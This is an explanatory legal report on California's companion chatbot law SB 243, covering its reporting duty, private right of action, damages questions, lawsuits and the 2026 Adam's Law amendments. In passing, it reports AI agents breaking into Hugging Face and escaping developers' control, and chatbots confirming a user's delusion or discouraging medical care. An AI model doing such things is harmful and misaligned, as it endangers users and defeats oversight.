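# California SB 243: annual reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention and the right to sue chatbot operators

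## How the reporting duty and the right to sue were written in 2025

Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) is a California statute on companion chatbots, AI systems that many people use as friends, mentors or romantic partners. State senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker introduced it on 30 January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation, called it one of the first US laws to regulate chatbots.

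The legislature relied on two provisions to hold companies accountable. Starting 1 July 2027, each operator of a companion chatbot platform must report annually to the Office of Suicide Prevention ("the office"), a unit of the California Department of Public Health. Anyone injured by a violation of the statute may also sue the operator for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This is called a private right of action because individuals can sue without waiting for a public official to act. Both provisions depend on duties set out elsewhere in the statute. Legislators rewrote several of those duties, along with the reporting requirement, a week before the final votes.

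The death behind the bill is that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made it. According to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, she alleges that the company drew her son in with addictive design features and inappropriate subject matter. She appeared with Padilla at a press conference for the bill and testified at several hearings. The Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* (2025) reports that by September 2025 supporters were also citing the death of a 16-year-old from Orange County, whose parents had sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

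### Who is covered, and what operators owe their users

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship across several interactions. An operator is any person who makes a platform with such chatbots available to a user in California. The definition of an operator has no size or revenue threshold.

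There are three exceptions:

- bots used only for customer service, a business's own operations, productivity and analysis of source information, internal research or technical assistance;
- bots inside video games that can reply only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to produce emotional responses in the user.

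The main dispute over scope was whether the definition covers general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, argued that "social needs" was too vague and asked whether a program that runs mock job interviews would meet them. John Bennett, the consultant who prepared *Companion chatbots* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 8 July, replied using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. In that hierarchy, social needs are needs for belonging, which friends, partners and family ordinarily fulfil and an interview trainer does not. Bennett considered it essential to include general-purpose models because people had formed intense attachments to them too. The statute still leaves "social needs" undefined. But its definition depends on what a system is capable of, and the first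 exception covers bots used *only* for the listed purposes, so an assistant that can also act as a companion is hard to place outside the definition.

An operator must clearly notify users that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it human. The operator must also maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's own life), suicide or self-harm, and may not let the chatbot engage with users without one. As part of the protocol, the operator must give users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm a notice referring them to a crisis line or similar service. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website.

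The operator has three further duties to any user it knows is a minor. It must disclose that the user is interacting with AI. It must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and to stop the chatbot from directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The operator must make a warning visible to every user that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

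### From January to July

The first version of the bill was narrower than the later ones. The January text, reproduced in full in CalMatters' record of the bill, *SB 243* (2025), applied to "chatbots", which it defined as user-created characters with a seeming personality, and most of its protections were for minors. It would have required operators to report annually to the State Department of Health Care Services how often they had detected suicidal ideation in minor users, how many times those minors went on to attempt suicide, how many of them died by suicide, and how often a chatbot had itself brought up suicidal ideation or actions. Operators seldom know what happens after a conversation, and the draft didn't say how they should find out about attempts or deaths. It also required regular third-party audits. The draft gave nobody a right to sue and contained no penalty of its own.

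Padilla's amendments of 24 March removed the counts of attempts and deaths and added the suicide protocol. They also gave people the right to sue if they suffer "injury in fact", meaning a concrete personal harm rather than just a breach of the rules. A successful plaintiff could obtain a court order, damages and attorney's fees. This section was renumbered later in the year, but its wording did not change. Padilla explained the right to sue at a July hearing covered in the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025). He conceded that the state's courts were close to collapse but argued that the harm needed its own remedy. Trade groups wanted the Attorney General to be the only enforcer.

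Four days later, on 28 March, the bill changed to cover companion chatbots and their users of every age. The count of suicidal ideation and the warning about suitability for minors now applied to all users.

Christian Kurpiewski, who wrote the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) for the 8 April hearing, noted that the Department of Health Care Services would receive the reports but had no instructions about what to do with them. He suggested that Padilla name another recipient and specify that the auditors must be independent. The 21 April text sent the reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention and required it to post the data on its website. The office was a more natural recipient because state law already made it responsible for monitoring suicide data, passing them on for use in prevention, and assessing prevention policies. The 3 July text required an independent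 third party to conduct the audits and required operators to post a high-level summary of the results on their websites, free of charge.

In the spring, the Senate's fiscal staff called the bill's cost to the Department of Public Health unknown and potentially significant. By August, the department had told the Assembly that its existing staff could collect and publish the data. Fiscal staff in both houses expected the right to sue to bring additional court cases, at about $1,000 for each hour of courtroom time, but did not estimate how many.

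| Text of (2025) | Contents of the annual report | Recipient | Outside audits | Right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Ideation detected in minors; attempts and deaths among them; times a chatbot raised suicide | Department of Health Care Services | Yes | No |
| 24 March | Ideation detected in minors; times a chatbot raised suicide | Department of Health Care Services | Yes | Yes |
| 28 March | Ideation detected in all users; times a chatbot raised suicide | Department of Health Care Services | Yes | Yes |
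| 21 April | Same two counts | The office, which must post the data | Yes | Yes |
| 3 July | Same two counts | The office | Yes, independent, with a public summary | Yes |
| 4 September (enacted) | Referral notices issued; descriptions of protocols; from 1 July 2027 | The office | No | Yes |

### The compelled-speech warning

By July the report consisted of two numbers about what people and chatbots had said to each other. This raised a problem under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. In April, Kurpiewski had listed the reporting of statistics among the free speech issues. Shiran Zohar developed the point in the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2025), written for the hearing of 15 July.

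Zohar's precedent was *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. AB 587, a 2022 California law, had required social media companies to report to the state how they defined and moderated controversial categories of speech, such as hate speech, misinformation and extremism. The court treated these reports as compelled speech that was non-commercial and content-based. Such a requirement must survive strict scrutiny, which means the state has to show a compelling interest and use narrowly tailored means. The judges found that California had less burdensome ways to pursue its aims, and blocked key parts of the law as likely unconstitutional.

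The comparison arose because SB 243 would require operators to identify and count a particular kind of expression in their users' conversations. Zohar wrote that these conversations are often intimate and sometimes therapeutic, and that a court might see even having to report an anonymous total as a burden on a company's editorial decisions about what its chatbot should say in such conversations.

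The same analysis, which CalMatters reproduces in full, also gives reasons why the counts may be more defensible than the reports under AB 587. SB 243 required less of companies, and less often. It did not make them adopt any particular speech policy, or define or regulate controversial categories of content. It concerned signs of suicide risk, where the state's interest is plainly compelling, rather than political or ideological opinion. Zohar was less worried about the notice that a chatbot is artificial and expected it to survive, because courts judge compelled statements of uncontroversial fact by a more lenient standard, which goes back to the Supreme Court's *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985).

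The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a group that defends civil liberties online, also raised First Amendment objections to the bill, but to other sections. The letter that the committees quoted contained no objection to the report. The EFF objected to a requirement, in the bill since January, that operators take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging greater use. It called this a blanket restriction on speech and doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify imposing it on adults. It accepted that preventing suicide is probably a compelling interest, but said the protocol requirement was vague because the words "including, but not limited to" left operators unsure what else a sufficient protocol must contain. It also argued that the warning about minors wrongly presumed that every companion chatbot is a risk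 to them.

Zohar wrote that Padilla was interested in tailoring the reporting section more narrowly, and suggested that he look for wording that would avoid the problem in *X Corp.* and still produce useful data. According to the Daily Journal, Padilla told the committee that he was willing to keep working on the First Amendment concerns.

### The September rewrite

The amendments of 4 September replaced the two counts with the number of referral notices the operator issued in the preceding calendar year. Operators must also describe their protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation by users, and for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions. As in every earlier version, the report may not contain personal information about users. A new sentence requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", although operators no longer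 have to report any such measurement. The reporting duty starts on 1 July 2027. Earlier drafts set no separate date, so reporting would have begun with the rest of the statute in January 2026.

The changes removed the audits and the public summaries. Operators had been required to report on themselves since the first draft, with audits to check their compliance, so Bennett was being generous in telling the Assembly floor, in a written summary, that self-reporting had replaced the audits. In July, Bennett had defended the audits because they kept companies from "grading their own homework". Audits did not return until Adam's Law amended the statute in September 2026.

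The amendments made that day also removed the duty concerning rewards and engagement, and added exceptions for productivity tools, video games and smart speakers. The bill had previously required notice that a chatbot is artificial at the start of every interaction and every three hours after that. The amended version required the notice only where a reasonable person would be misled, but kept the three-hour reminder for known minors. These changes narrowed the right to sue, even though its wording stayed the same, because a plaintiff must point to a violation of the chapter, which now contained fewer duties.

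The enacted wording largely addresses the compelled-speech warning as it applies to the reported numbers. Operators issue referral notices under a duty found elsewhere in the statute, and a count of those notices is closer to a record of safety measures than to a description of what users said. The enacted text drops the count of occasions on which the chatbot raised suicide, which would have made companies characterise the speech of their own products. Some of the difficulty remains, because a notice is due only when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so the operator must still sort conversations by their content before it can count notices.

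The protocol descriptions are more exposed to challenge. AB 587 failed because the state made companies explain how they defined and moderated kinds of content, and describing how an operator detects and removes suicidal ideation is rather similar. No earlier draft had required these descriptions in the report, though the bill had required operators to publish details of their protocol since 28 March. One of Zohar's reasons for confidence has also weakened. In July the protocol was for "addressing" suicidal thoughts that a user expressed, but the enacted protocol is for preventing the chatbot from producing certain content, which comes nearer to a speech policy prescribed by the state. Zohar's other reasons, that the subject is suicide and not politics and that the report is short and annual, are as strong as before. A challenger would probably do better against the descriptions than against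 the number, and since the statute is severable, a court could strike down the requirement for descriptions and keep the requirement for the number.

The EFF got one of the three changes it wanted, the removal of the duty on rewards. The open-ended protocol wording it objected to and the warning about minors remain.

The analysts who summarised the September text for the Senate and Assembly floors gave no reason for the change to the counts. Padilla may have rewritten them because of *X Corp.*, since he had said he would work on the problem and the new count is easier to defend. But the same amendments also addressed several industry complaints that had nothing to do with the First Amendment.

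### Who left, who came round, and the votes

Tech Oversight California, an advocacy group that had backed the bill since the spring, withdrew its support three days after the amendments. In *SB 243*, a letter to Padilla, the group's executive director, Haworth (2025), objected that the amendments cut back notices to users, set a very low bar for keeping sexual content from young people and protected only minors whose age the operator actually knew. They also exempted games and smart speakers, eliminated the independent audits and delayed reporting until July 2027, which Haworth called "an unacceptably long wait" when people were already being harmed. Haworth considered the remaining bill "little more than value signaling" that would give parents a false sense of protection. The letter does not mention the replacement of the two counts, which changed what the public will learn from the reports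 more than the delay did.

The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics also withdrew, according to *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025), a report by the radio station KFI AM 640 that draws on the Sacramento Bee. Haworth told the press that the bill was now "worse than doing nothing". Padilla replied that it was a first step, and that he needed a bill that could work in practice and that the governor would sign.

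Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children and technology, and Tech Oversight turned to AB 1064. That bill would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harming them, for example by encouraging self-harm. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025) presents AB 1064 as the only bill before the governor that would protect children from companion chatbots. The group sponsored AB 1064, so its low opinion of the rival bill deserves somewhat less weight. Haworth's objections can be checked against the text, and they are accurate.

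One opponent, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), changed its position. In its July testimony against SB 243, CCIA (2025) warned that the bill would impose costs on tools never designed as companions. On 9 September its regional policy manager, Aodhan Downey, praised the bill for making children safer without "an overbroad ban on AI products". The release containing this praise, CCIA's *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025), still lists a ban on addictive rewards among the bill's contents, although the amendments had deleted it five days earlier. CCIA then asked Newsom to veto AB 1064. One of CCIA's directors told the Daily Journal that she believed TechNet would request a veto of SB 243.

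The official lists of supporters and opponents are a poor guide to opinion on the final wording. The Senate's analysts named five supporters in May. Their list of 10 September has three: the California State Association of Psychiatrists, the National AI Youth Council and, newly added, the California Initiative on Technology and Democracy. Tech Oversight, Common Sense Media and the pediatricians are no longer listed. In the letter the analysts quoted in September, the psychiatrists praised the bill for tracking suicidal ideation detected among minors, but that count was no longer in the text. The listed opponents were the California Chamber of Commerce, the Civil Justice Association of California, TechNet, the EFF and, despite its statement of 9 September, CCIA.

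Legislators were less divided than the lobbyists. The bill passed its three Senate committees without a vote against it, and the full Senate passed it 28 to 5 on 3 June. In the Assembly, it cleared the privacy committee 11 to 1, the judiciary committee 9 to 1 and the appropriations committee 13 to 1. After the amendments, the Assembly passed it 59 to 1 on 10 September, with Carl DeMaio opposed. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 33 to 3 the next day. *Companion chatbots*, the California Legislature's floor analysis available to senators for that vote, stated that the amendments "significantly narrow the requirements imposed by the bill".

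Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October and vetoed AB 1064 the same day. According to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, he agreed with the aim of AB 1064 but thought its restrictions were so broad that they might lead to a total ban on minors using companion chatbots.

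## The right to sue, in force since January 2026

Section 22605 of California's Business and Professions Code contains SB 243's entire right to sue. As enacted, it allows "a person who suffers injury in fact as a result of a violation" to sue for an injunction, for damages and for reasonable legal costs, including lawyers' fees. The damages are $1,000 for each violation, or the plaintiff's actual damages if those are higher.

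The section lets any "person" sue, while most of the duties in the chapter concern a "user". A parent with an injury of her own might therefore sue, and California law generally lets a dead user's estate pursue a claim the user had. Plaintiffs can sue over a violation of any duty in the chapter, including the duty to report. They do not have to prove that the operator was careless, though the duties to minors apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor. Operators get no grace period to fix a breach, and the chapter does not cap total damages.

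The injury must result from a violation, and offering a chatbot is not in itself a violation. Someone whose depression deepened over months of conversation must identify a duty that the operator breached, such as the duty to maintain a suicide protocol, and show that the breach made a difference. Adam's Law, a 2026 statute with its own remedies, grew out of a bill that instead linked harm to the use of a chatbot. The bill's "covered harms" are those "proximately caused by the use of" a companion chatbot, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, *SB 1119*.

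An injunction is a court order, for example to start sending referral notices, and it can protect users who never sued. Litigants in the United States normally pay their own lawyers even when they win, so a $1,000 claim would usually cost more to bring than it could recover. Section 22605 requires an operator that loses to pay the plaintiff's legal fees, but it doesn't give an operator that wins the right to recover its own fees from the plaintiff.

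### How much injury is enough

In July 2025 Shiran Zohar, writing for the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary, relied on the "injury in fact" requirement to keep out trivial suits. The phrase comes from federal constitutional law, which requires harm that is concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent. Zohar's examples were a worsened mental health condition, self-harm, and a diagnosable psychological injury that follows a chatbot's failure to disclose that it is artificial or to respond properly to suicidal thoughts. A user would have no claim over a missing disclosure alone.

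California's courts have given the phrase the same meaning in a related statute. Since 2004 the Unfair Competition Law, the state's general statute against unlawful business practices, has required private plaintiffs to have suffered injury in fact and lost money or property. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), a case about locks falsely labelled as made in the USA, the California Supreme Court held that the voters who added this requirement had adopted the federal test for injury in fact. In *Limon v. Circle K Stores* (2022), a state appeals court rejected a job applicant's claim over a defective disclosure form because the form had done him no harm. Zohar's conclusion that a breach alone does not support a claim therefore looks sound.

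But the threshold is lower than Zohar's examples suggest. The *Kwikset* court accepted that an "identifiable trifle" can be enough, and it treated money spent on a product because of a false label as an injury. Section 22605 does not even require lost money. Suppose a user pays $20 for a month with a chatbot she believes is human, and would not have paid if the operator had given the required notice. She has arguably suffered an injury in fact worth $20, and she can claim $1,000. The section also does not require a diagnosis, so a court would have to decide how much ordinary distress is concrete enough.

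### Would the $1,000 minimum matter?

Zohar assumed that anyone able to show an injury would claim actual damages, which would "almost certainly" exceed $1,000. A coalition led by TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, however, told the committee that private suits are "an overly punitive method of enforcement" because they expose operators to liability for trivial violations, such as a glitch that stops a three-hour reminder from appearing.

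The coalition's example is weak under the enacted text, which requires the reminder only for users the operator knows are minors. A teenager would also have to show that a missed reminder caused real harm. The cost of defending a doubtful claim is a more plausible worry, because a complaint that alleges distress may last long enough in court that settling becomes cheaper than winning. The coalition also warned that private suits encourage settlements out of public view.

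Zohar's assumption holds for a seriously injured person with one violation to complain of. It fails for small injuries like the $20 subscription, and it can fail for large ones when the violations are numerous. A user with $25,000 in therapy bills would claim actual damages if the court found one violation. If it found 40, the statutory minimum would come to $40,000 and exceed the bills. (This assumes that the court compares the totals, which is the more natural reading of the damages clause but not the only one.)

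Before the governor signed the bill, *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned of potentially significant litigation risk, including for education platforms whose "study buddy" chatbots encourage students and keep up a dialogue with them. The size of that risk depends on two phrases in the law that no reported decision has yet interpreted.

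### One missed referral

The duty most likely to matter in a suicide case is in section 22602(b), which bars a chatbot from engaging with users "unless the operator maintains a protocol" that includes referral notices. Because detection software makes mistakes, an operator with a working protocol will sometimes fail to show the notice to a user who needs it.

The operator would argue that it maintained a protocol and that the statute requires nothing more. The same section states other duties more directly. An operator "shall issue" the notice that a chatbot is artificial and must "provide" the three-hour reminder. Legislators did not similarly write that an operator shall issue a referral whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

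The plaintiff would answer that a protocol must work "by providing a notification", so one that fails to provide it is not the protocol the statute requires. The reporting section slightly supports this argument because it refers to referral notices issued "pursuant to Section 22602", as if that section directly required them. Zohar's example of a valid claim was a user who has a mental health episode after the chatbot omits a legally required referral. Zohar was commenting on the July draft, but that draft also made the referral part of a protocol.

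A court would probably excuse an isolated miss by a system that generally works, because otherwise the duty to have a protocol would become a duty to detect every case. But if a chatbot fails to refer the same person dozens of times, that is good evidence that the operator has not put its protocol into practice.

### A message, a conversation or a user

The chapter does not define "violation". Suppose a user expressed suicidal thoughts three times in each of 40 conversations and never received a referral. She can prove that the missing referrals harmed her, but her actual damages are small. If the operator's failure to protect her counts as a single violation, she recovers $1,000. If each conversation counts as a violation, she recovers $40,000, and if each message expressing suicidal thoughts counts as one, she recovers $120,000.

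Suppose many users had the same experience and one of them brings a class action, a suit on behalf of everyone in the same position.

| Unit of violation | One injured user | 100 injured users | 1,000 injured users |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | $1,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Conversation | $40,000 | $4 million | $40 million |
| Message | $120,000 | $12 million | $120 million |

The columns count injured users, which limits the totals more than anything else in the section. A company's records could show that 1,000 people received no referral, but not which of them were harmed as a result. Each class member would very likely have to prove an injury, because section 22605 gives damages to "a person who suffers injury in fact". In the *Tobacco II Cases* (2009), the California Supreme Court required only the named plaintiff to show injury, but that was a class action under the Unfair Competition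 Law, which does not let private plaintiffs recover damages. Judges are reluctant to certify a class when the main issue differs from one member to the next, as the cause of a decline in mental health would.

Illinois shows what can happen without that limit. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without consent, for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if greater. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that plaintiffs need no injury beyond the violation itself. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), employees had scanned their fingerprints to use company computers. The court held 4–3 that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that a class of up to 9,500 workers could claim more than $17 billion. The majority thought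 trial judges had discretion to award less and invited the legislature to reconsider. In August 2024 Illinois amended the act to allow each person at most one recovery for repeated collection of the same data by the same method.

Plaintiffs could argue that California's legislature passed SB 243 with the words "per violation" and no limit per person more than a year after the Illinois amendment, which suggests that it accepted damages multiplying with each violation. Operators could respond that the Illinois court was applying a statute that forbids a discrete act, the collection of a fingerprint, while SB 243 requires an operator to keep a protocol in place.

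California's own cases on counting violations concern civil penalties, which go to the government. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), about the door-to-door sale of encyclopedias, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each customer deceived, however many false statements the seller had made to that customer. Later courts have been more flexible, and in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) an appeals court accepted a count based on individual marketing communications. Judges in penalty cases can offset a high count by choosing a small sum for each violation, but section 22605 fixes the sum at $1,000, which gives a judge a reason to count cautiously.

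Courts seem most likely to count one violation of the suicide protocol requirement per user. A plaintiff can argue that 40 missed referrals prove the operator had no working protocol, which helps her establish liability but also makes those missed referrals look like results of a single breach. Her best reply is that the operator must stop the chatbot from "engaging with users" while no protocol exists, so each conversation is a new violation. Counting several violations per user is easier to justify for the three-hour reminder, which the operator must give a minor repeatedly.

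### Private suits or the Attorney General

The coalition proposed addressing this uncertainty by leaving enforcement to the Attorney General. It argued that a single enforcer would be more consistent, and that companies could learn from earlier judgments and ask a regulator how to comply. The argument has some merit, because courts in different counties may interpret "maintains" and "per violation" differently for years, and SB 243 does not assign any agency to issue guidance.

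The case for private suits is that a public official chooses which cases to bring and may bring none. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. A month later, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was "encouraged" by the company's response and by a talk with its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's 2026 suit against Character.AI as the first by any state over an AI chatbot, but families had been suing since October 2024. Penalties won by an attorney general also go to public funds, so injured users would still need their own remedy, as Padilla had argued in committee.

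SB 243 allows public enforcement alongside private suits. Section 22606 preserves remedies under other law, including the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful" business practice. Courts treat a breach of almost any other statute as unlawful for this purpose. The Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can seek an injunction and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, without showing that anyone was injured. A coalition worried about trivial glitches therefore had at least as much reason to fear the public enforcer it preferred, who can pursue a harmless breach when a private plaintiff cannot.

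Bonta has become more active since 2025. On 29 September 2026 he served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the department is also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. In November he sued OpenAI over the break-in. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which he would also use for SB 243, but it does not concern companion chatbots.

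Private plaintiffs who lost money or property can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but only for an injunction and the return of what they paid. Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under this law in November 2026. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) again concerns AI agents that escaped their developers' control.

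### The lawsuits so far

No suit under section 22605 had surfaced by early December 2026, though one could have been filed unnoticed in a county court. The well-known chatbot cases rely on older law, mostly because they predate SB 243. California courts presume that a new statute does not apply to earlier conduct unless the legislature clearly provides otherwise, and SB 243 contains no such provision. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in a Florida federal court a year before Newsom signed the bill, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reports three more federal complaints from September 2025, at least one in Colorado. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), filed in San Francisco in August 2025, lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, violation of the Unfair Competition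 Law and wrongful death.

Suits filed in 2026 have followed the same pattern because they concern events of 2025. Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group, is behind several of them:

- Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who died by suicide in July 2025. Her mother makes the same seven claims as the Raines.
- Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) is on behalf of a 34-year-old Californian who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. He alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that he was Jesus Christ and gave no crisis hotline when he asked for help.
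- Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) concerns a man who alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly discouraged him from seeking medical attention before a catastrophic medical episode.

Lines's lawyers did cite one new law, which took effect the same day as SB 243 and prohibits AI systems from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. The lawyers argue that this presumption applies even when the law gives individuals no right to sue. Applying a 2026 statute to conversations in 2025 seems a stretch, but the same argument would suit SB 243 well in cases about conduct after it took effect. A plaintiff could use a missing protocol to prove negligence and also seek punitive damages, which section 22605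 does not offer.

SB 243 will not automatically apply to deaths after it took effect. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died earlier that year sued OpenAI in a California court. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medication. SB 243 has no rule about medical advice. The same month, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one of them over the suicide of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. The announcement lists claims from product liability to encouragement of suicide, but none under SB 243.

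The group expects these three to join the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, which brings the California suits against OpenAI before one San Francisco court. The families there do not yet know whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

### How operators would defend themselves

Many consumer services make users agree to private arbitration and give up class actions, and federal law generally requires courts to enforce such terms. Such a clause could split the class in the table above into hundreds of separate claims. It is less effective against children, who can usually disown their contracts, and against parents who sue for their own losses and never agreed to the terms. California's Supreme Court also refuses to enforce clauses that bar people from seeking, in any forum, an injunction for the public's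 benefit. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California declined to send ChatGPT users' claims to arbitration, but that dispute was about cloud computing and was with Microsoft, which does not operate ChatGPT.

Operators would also invoke the First Amendment. Legal experts said in the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025) that the Raine case could depend on whether the amendment protects ChatGPT's output. In Garcia's case, the judge declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech, and the settlement left the question open. Under SB 243, the defence is stronger against a claim that the chatbot produced suicide content, where the court would be penalising what the chatbot said, than against a claim over a missing notice, where the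 operator only had to provide a short factual message.

Causation is likely to be the plaintiff's hardest obstacle. In a Florida case over a mass shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what a user planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. SB 243 creates a statutory duty, which largely removes that part of the dispute, but the plaintiff must still show that the missing referral made a difference. An operator would point out that many people ignore hotline numbers, and that California courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation.

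The existing complaints contain material that supports this defence. Alice Carrier, the developer in Montreal, received suggestions to call a crisis line in 2024 and told ChatGPT in 2025 that she did not want to. Lines's complaint describes hotline information as a "surface-level" response that "created a false impression of safety" while the conversation went on. His lawyers need that argument to show that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, but a plaintiff under section 22605 who never received a referral would have to argue that hotline information would have helped.

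## What Adam's Law changed in September 2026

Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI. Padilla wrote it with Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California Senate's press release *A Victory for Children*.

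Most of Adam's Law is a new chapter on children's use of companion chatbots, but it also amends SB 243. The final text, which the California State Assembly approved on 31 August, deletes subdivision (c) of section 22602, which contained the three duties to known minors: the AI disclosure, the three-hour reminder and the measures against sexual content. The provisions on the annual report and the right to sue keep their 2025 wording.

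The deletion was probably a response to a complaint from TechNet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of the 25 June draft, lists no change to SB 243. It quotes TechNet's objection that operators would face two standards each for reminders and sexual content, as well as two suicide protocols, and it suggests that Padilla align the laws. He aligned them only in part, so from July 2027 an operator with child users will still need a suicide protocol under each statute.

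### What plaintiffs can still sue over

From 1 January 2027, a person injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue over four duties:

- the notice that a chatbot is artificial, where a reasonable person would be misled;
- the suicide protocol, including referral notices and the published details;
- the warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors;
- the annual report, once that duty begins in July 2027.

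Adults lose nothing, because the deleted duties protected only minors. Children keep the four claims above, with the $1,000 minimum. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) leaves the annual report out of its list of duties that people can sue over, but section 22605 covers any violation of the chapter. The omission hardly matters, since few people could show that a missing report injured them.

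### Six months without the duties to minors

California statutes normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, and SB 1119 sets no later date for the deletion. The replacement duties are in section 21812, which starts on 1 July 2027. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a summary for the law firm ZwillGen, gives the same two dates.

From January to June 2027, therefore, neither statute will require the break reminder, the automatic disclosure to minors or the measures against sexual content. One new duty begins in January, when operators must either determine users' ages or give every user the protections meant for children. But the sections containing those protections don't take effect until July, so an operator that chooses the second option will have nothing to apply before then.

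This looks like a drafting accident. Large companies are unlikely to exploit the gap, because they would have to remove features in January and rebuild them by July. OpenAI's letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), describes break reminders and limits on sexual content that the company already applies to teenagers. The gap matters more for a child who uses a less careful service. If its chatbot sends her sexual images in March 2027, she has no claim under either statute for the operator's failure to prevent them, and must rely on older law such as negligence.

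### Claims over breaches in 2026

SB 1119 has no saving clause, a provision that would preserve claims over earlier breaches of the deleted duties. Section 9605 of California's Government Code treats words that an amendment omits as repealed, and words it leaves unchanged as having been in force throughout. Claims over the suicide protocol therefore survive the amendment.

Claims over a missing reminder or disclosure in 2026 are not protected from the repeal. In *Governing Board v. Mann* (1977), the California Supreme Court restated the rule that repealing a statute without a saving clause ends pending actions based solely on that statute, unless the rights have already vested. Later courts have generally held that a purely statutory right vests only at final judgment, so suing before January would not protect the claim.

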